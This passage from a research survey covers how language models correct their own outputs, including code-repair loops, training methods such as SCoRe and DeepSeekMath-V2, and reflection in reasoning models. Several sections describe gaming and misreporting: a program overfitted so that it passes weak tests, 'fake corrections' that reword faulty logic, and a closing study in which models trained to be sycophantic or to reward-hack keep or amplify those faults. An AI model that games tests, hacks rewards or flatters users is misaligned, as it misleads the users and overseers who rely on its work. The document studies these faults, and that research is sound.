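| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair from test output seems to have gained 12.2 points over a single attempt, while fresh attempts gained 18.3. Showing the model the test output was never reliably better than giving it the bare notice. Fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every model size. The tests still mattered in all four conditions because they determined which attempt was kept.

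Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it couldn't. Adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, so the extra length didn't cause the loss. The loss was largest for models with poor first attempts. Two models from a different family, DeepSeek-Coder, fit this pattern. Showing the failed program lowered the score by 13.8 points for the one that solved 20.1% of the problems at first, but by only 4.5 points for the one that solved 60.8%.

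Larger models may benefit more from repair. In Arimbur's comparison, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with five fresh attempts than with repair (79.9% to 76.8%), but repair scored higher for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% to 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% to 86.0%). The two methods tied for Qwen3 32B. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than the fresh attempts.

These margins are four to six problems out of 164. The experiment also ran repair at temperature 0 and fresh attempts at 0.8, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from that of temperature. In another part of the study, Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt score varied by three points between runs with the same prompt. The crossover from fresh attempts to repair is plausible, but the evidence for its exact location is weak.

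*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* suggests another reason why repair often adds little. A failing program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if another first attempt at the same task had passed. Repair therefore worked mostly on tasks that fresh attempts could also solve.

### Failure messages that don't explain the error

A failed test doesn't always show how to fix the program. In Arimbur's HumanEval experiment, models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and returned a wrong answer. The first two errors produce messages that identify a specific fault, while a wrong answer may come from anywhere in the program's logic. Logical errors may also be harder to fix even with a good explanation.

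More detailed feedback doesn't always help. In Verma's experiment, small models did no better with test output that gave the failing input, the expected value and the returned value than with a bare notice of failure. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* concludes that execution feedback helped only when models used it to make effective changes.

A better diagnosis of the same failure can lead to more successful repairs. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason through the error before repairing it, two rounds of repair gained 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 for a minimal prompt. Some of that difference may be variation between runs. Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations with ones written by human programmers, which raised the share of repaired programs that passed from 33.3% to 52.6%. The same model made the repairs in both cases, so much of the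 difficulty lay in working out what had gone wrong.

### Search with an external score

Some checks return a number instead of a pass or fail, which lets a program compare imperfect candidates and build on the best. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested 15 models in such a search on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, packing items into as few bins as possible, fitting equations to data and improving prompts.

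The search keeps a pool of candidates. In each of 30 generations, a program picks parents from the top fifth of the pool, favouring higher scores. The model writes ten variants, the program scores them, and only the highest-scoring candidates remain in the pool. A bad variant therefore can't replace a good candidate, whereas it can in standard Self-Refine.

Models with similar initial ability often finished with very different scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the local refinement rate, the share of valid variants that score higher than their parents. A statistical model based on initial ability and the size of changes explained 20% of the variation in final scores, and adding this rate raised that to 37%. Novelty alone did not predict success. The best optimisers made frequent small improvements, and their candidates gradually clustered around good solutions. Weaker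 ones drifted between distant solutions, making occasional large gains followed by long periods without progress.

The refinement rate nearly duplicates the measure of success, because a model that often beats its parents will usually finish with a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore intervened by generating a growing share of the variants with a weaker refiner that had similar initial ability. Scores fell steadily on the route and bin-packing tasks, and less consistently on prompts. This is better evidence that refinement matters, though swapping models also changes the search in other ways.

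Staying close to an earlier program helped in these results but was harmful in Verma's, probably because the starting points differed. Verma's models were given a program that had just failed, while the search gave models only its best candidates. Small changes are wasteful unless the starting program is already near a good solution, so the score has to identify such a program.

### Tests that miss errors

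The repaired median function would still crash on an empty list, but neither test uses one, so the loop returns the function as finished. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a similar failure in a real program that decodes position reports. The correct fix was one check that enough data remained before reading a status field. The model added six checks, one of which could make the program skip the time field in an incomplete message, read that field's contents as the status, and record a wrong position. Every test passed because none contained a message cut off at that point.

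Common benchmarks can also have few tests per problem. Guo and colleagues report that the original MBPP problems had an average of three tests each, while the expanded set they used had 105. For HumanEval, the average rose from 10 to 784. Some programs counted as correct under the original tests may fail the expanded ones.

A loop can also overfit a program to its tests. A median function that returns 2.5 for any list of four numbers would pass both tests in the earlier example. *Improving Code Efficiency with Iterative Refinement using LLMs* found overfitting in loops that revise programs to run faster, when every step had to be an improvement. Noise in the measurements caused further errors. The paper's method accepts changes more freely but still prioritizes correctness. A simpler safeguard is to keep some tests out of the loop for a final check.

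A repair that satisfies one requirement may break another. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked security checks while models repeatedly repaired infrastructure code, the files that define servers and networks. In the study's standard mode, there were 2,639 cases in which a check passed and then later failed. Only 36.6% of these checks passed again in the same run, usually after one more repair. A loop that reruns every check after each change can at least detect these failures and restore an earlier version.

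A proof checker such as Lean provides a stronger check than ordinary tests because it verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, whereas tests try only selected inputs. A model can fail many times and still finish with a valid proof, because the checker rejects each invalid attempt and returns an error. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement of the theorem differs from what its author meant, in which case the loop can return a valid proof of the wrong claim.

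## Training models to correct themselves

Experiments with prompts measure the correction and corruption rates a model already has, and training can change both rates by changing the model's weights. Many models in the accuracy tests spoiled more answers than they fixed when prompted, but they might still learn to revise well if trained to. Researchers can use correct answers during training and withhold them during testing, so that the test still measures intrinsic self-correction.

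### Why imitating corrections fails

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training a model to imitate successful corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt MATH problems twice and built training data from the results in two ways. STaR kept only the cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. Pair-SFT joined a wrong answer to a right answer to the same problem, as if the model had corrected itself. They also made a version of each dataset that included examples with two right answers, to discourage needless changes.

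The table compares these methods with SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method that Kumar and colleagues developed next. The correction and corruption rates are calculated from the published shares of problems whose answers changed.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
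| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Imitation mostly taught the model not to change its answers. In the extreme case, it never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then changes little or nothing.

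Another problem was that the first answers in Pair-SFT's training data came from the original model, but training changes the mistakes a model makes. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own. Similarly, on code, the Pair-SFT model repaired another model's programs nearly as well as SCoRe did (59.8% compared with 60.6%), but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

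### How SCoRe works

Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model is trained on answers it has just generated. Collapse is still possible, since a model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages.

In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward for being correct. A penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the main way to earn more reward is to revise better. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also receives a bonus for improvement:

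$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\alpha$ is 2, a second answer earns 3 for fixing a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. When the reward for the first answer is added, fixing a mistake earns 3 and giving two right answers earns 2. This could in principle encourage wrong first answers, but the accuracy of first answers was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

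On the 500 test problems, SCoRe's revisions corrected 29 of 200 wrong answers and spoiled 7 of 300 right ones. Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from the lower corruption rate. At SCoRe's starting accuracy of 60%, reducing that rate from 30.0% to 2.3% adds 16.6 points, while the higher correction rate adds only 1.9. If the rates stayed constant across rounds, the fixed point would rise from 24% to 86%. But Kumar and colleagues trained the model to revise only once, so later rounds might work less well.

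Removing either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision, to 2.2 and 2.6 points respectively. Each difference is only about ten problems, so it is weak evidence of how much that part contributes. A model trained only to answer once had slightly better first answers (61.8%) but lost 2.4 points when it revised them.

SCoRe also improved on self-consistency, which usually beats prompted revision. With 32 answers per problem, voting over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5. In a separate code experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe on MBPP problems improved from 52.4% to 64.6% when it revised its HumanEval programs, while the model without this training improved from 53.7% to 56.7%.

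### Correcting single steps

A model can also learn to catch a mistake before it finishes a solution. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) describes a two-stage method for this. In the first stage, the model is given the correct beginning of a solution and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second, the wrong step is left in the solution, and the model learns to prefer a continuation that flags and replaces it over one that builds on it. A variant adds error explanations written by GPT-4o.

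The experiments covered seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested Step-DPO, an earlier method that is essentially the first stage alone, so comparing the results shows how much the correction stage adds.

| Training | Average gain on MATH | Average gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 0.90 points | 0.31 points |
| Both stages | 1.11 points | 0.69 points |
| Both stages, with GPT-4o's explanations | 1.36 points | 0.87 points |

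Most of the gain on MATH came from learning to write better steps. Training one Qwen2 model on corrections without the first stage lowered its MATH score from 53.9% to 53.1%, while using both stages raised it to 55.6%. Gains on two smaller tests were sometimes much larger. The largest was 10.9 points, of which Step-DPO alone produced 9.6.

Catching more errors did not lead to better answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, LEMMA and S²R flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps, compared with 33% for the two-stage method. Yet they scored 48.5% and 48.7% on MATH, below both the two-stage method (51.0%) and the model without this extra training (50.4%). False alarms could explain this, since a model that flags many errors may also change many correct steps.

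The method did produce some real corrections. In one problem, the model had to work out what share of five eight-hour days a custodian would need to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each. The untrained model divided the 20 hours of cleaning by one eight-hour day, got 250%, recognised that this was impossible and then repeated the same calculation. The trained model made the same mistake and at first blamed the wrong step, but eventually divided by all 40 working hours and got 50%.

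### Training a model to check proofs

Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, which may have no final answer to check. Even when a problem has one, flawed reasoning can lead to it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier model to judge the reasoning itself. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier learned to predict these scores.

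A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing faults. Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's critiques too, and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real. Adding the meta-verifier's ratings to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate.

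They then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Apart from a check of the format, the new reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ rewards an accurate and well-founded self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model declares perfect earns nothing, while the same proof with an honest and accurate assessment earns 0.24. A perfect proof that the model recognises as perfect earns 1. The model therefore does best by fixing the faults it can find, and by admitting those it can't fix.

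Shao and colleagues tested the resulting model on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model revised each proof until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts, and average scores rose substantially as that limit was raised to eight. The final verifier assigned those scores, and it could miss the same errors that the training signal missed. In a much larger search, with a pool of proofs and up to 16 rounds of refinement, the model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these competition results.

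Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a verifier without expert grading. A model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution, but finding it is easier when the model can compare that solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan had one copy of the model criticise answers using the reference solution, and trained another copy to produce similar critiques without it. They also rewarded the second copy for correctly judging whether an answer was right.

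The main tests used Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it rarely or never solved, with up to 20 rounds of revision. An untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled, much as in the essay experiment. On the easier set, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without revision, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with a trained one.

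Training the answering model inside this loop also improved its first answers. Wu and Raghunathan started from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Training it to use the verifier's feedback raised the accuracy of its first answers from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier mathematics problems, although the reward depended only on the last answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that training a model only to judge its own answers made it answer better.

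### Checking inside one long answer

Much of the checking that reasoning models do within a single answer confirms a result they have already reached. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every point where a candidate answer appeared, and counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

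More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The method can't detect mistakes that a model corrects before reaching its first candidate answer, so it may miss much of the useful checking.

Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's first candidate answers by 7.7 points but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1. Training two other models on examples with more reflection also mainly improved their first answers. Increasing the share of examples that contained a real correction from 0% to 100% did not make the models better at correcting mistakes. Training on reflective text may help because it exposes a model to several ways of solving a problem.

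Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reach the more negative conclusion that later solutions within an answer are more likely to spoil a correct first solution than to repair a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they report that later solutions spoiled a correct first solution in 15.5% of cases and repaired a wrong one in 5.4%, excluding cases where both solutions were correct. This is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' results for the same model and test, where stopping at the first candidate answer lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. Jiang, Dong and colleagues divide each answer into solutions, while Kang and colleagues divide it into candidate answers, which may explain some of the conflict.

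Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts that pointed to early errors in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. While the model was still on its first solution, it made a real correction in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, it made a "fake correction" in 64.2% of cases, rewording the text but keeping the same faulty logic, and refused to correct the error in 31.1%. This suggests that corrections work better before a model has settled on an answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) similarly found that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

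*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) also found evidence of real correction in models that reason through internal states instead of written text. On multiple-choice questions, one version switched from one stable answer to another in 32% of cases and was more accurate when it did. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, which looks more like rejecting a superficial match than guessing again.

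A model may also represent whether its reasoning is going well without being able to use that information. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026) trained small models on a search task and found that their activations revealed whether they were on the right track, but shifting the activations in the corresponding direction did not reliably improve their reasoning.

Prompting a reasoning model for another round usually adds little to its answer, as Lee and colleagues' checklist tests showed. Prompting it only when it is uncertain may work better. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found spontaneous changes of approach in only about 6.3% of over a million solutions by small models, and accuracy was usually lower when these changes occurred. When they asked models to reconsider answers generated with high uncertainty, accuracy on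 MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. Some of this gain may arise because the first attempts were chosen for being unusually uncertain, and a second try would tend to be more typical. More rounds can also help a model trained to check its work, as DeepSeekMath-V2 shows, especially if it ran out of space on the first attempt.

### Where the outside information enters

These experiments show that a model can correct itself without outside information at the time of use, but the successful methods all relied on outside information during training. SCoRe used correct answers, the step-level method used pairs of right and wrong steps, and DeepSeekMath-V2 started from experts' scores. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier learned from reference solutions. In one variant, Wu and Raghunathan removed the reference solutions and had the answering model provide its own feedback. Its accuracy after 20 rounds was 39.4%,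 compared with 43.3% for the full method and 30.4% for the model before this training. The variant's reward still depended on whether the final answer matched the known one.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles instead of an answer key. In its first stage, a model responds to prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, critiques each response against a given principle and rewrites it. The process can repeat with other principles. The developers then train a model on the revised responses so that it learns to give similar responses without the critique and revision steps. It also learns any unnoticed mistakes that remain in the revised responses. People choose the principles, but they don't need to label each response as harmful or harmless.

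### When consistency entrenches a fault

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, June 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own outputs without being given correct answers. Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself across different samples, prompts or formats. One of the seven methods tested was a single round of self-refinement, in which the model drafted a response, reviewed and improved it, and trained on the improved version.

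Africa and Mani first trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults: sycophancy, reward hacking, reliance on misleading patterns in the data, or emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to broader harmful behaviour. To induce sycophancy, they used about 20 examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. They tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers, such as 8 for 48 and 18. They then applied consistency training and measured each fault again, in 602 runs in total.

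The table gives the average change in percentage points for models with up to 20 billion parameters. A positive number means the fault got worse. The middle column shows a control in which the model trained on its first drafts without revising or selecting them.

| Fault | Self-refinement | Training on first drafts | Average of five methods that generate training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −11.6 | −7.1 | −9.1 |
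| Emergent misalignment | −5.3 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Misleading patterns | +0.1 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | +7.8 | −0.7 | +4.2 |

Results varied widely between runs. The paper also gives a figure of −9.9 for self-refinement's effect on reward hacking. Across all methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, which is strong evidence that consistency training tends to make it worse. The evidence that the revision step was responsible is weaker, because the difference between self-refinement and training on first drafts was not statistically significant. The increase also depended on earlier training. Averaged over the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions.

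Africa and Mani suggest that a fault survives training on a model's own outputs if it appears in much the same form each time. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, so this training could reinforce sycophancy and weaken reward hacking. Larger models may hack rewards more consistently. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points, but emergent misalignment fell by 22.

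The two methods that don't generate new training examples reduced reward hacking the most, by 48.5 and 55.2 points. But models trained with them scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the other methods left scores at about 52%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from damage to the models' general abilities.

Africa and Mani also tried selecting training examples with a reward model separate from the model being trained. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell again, but sycophancy still rose, which suggests that an outside signal corrects only the faults it penalises.
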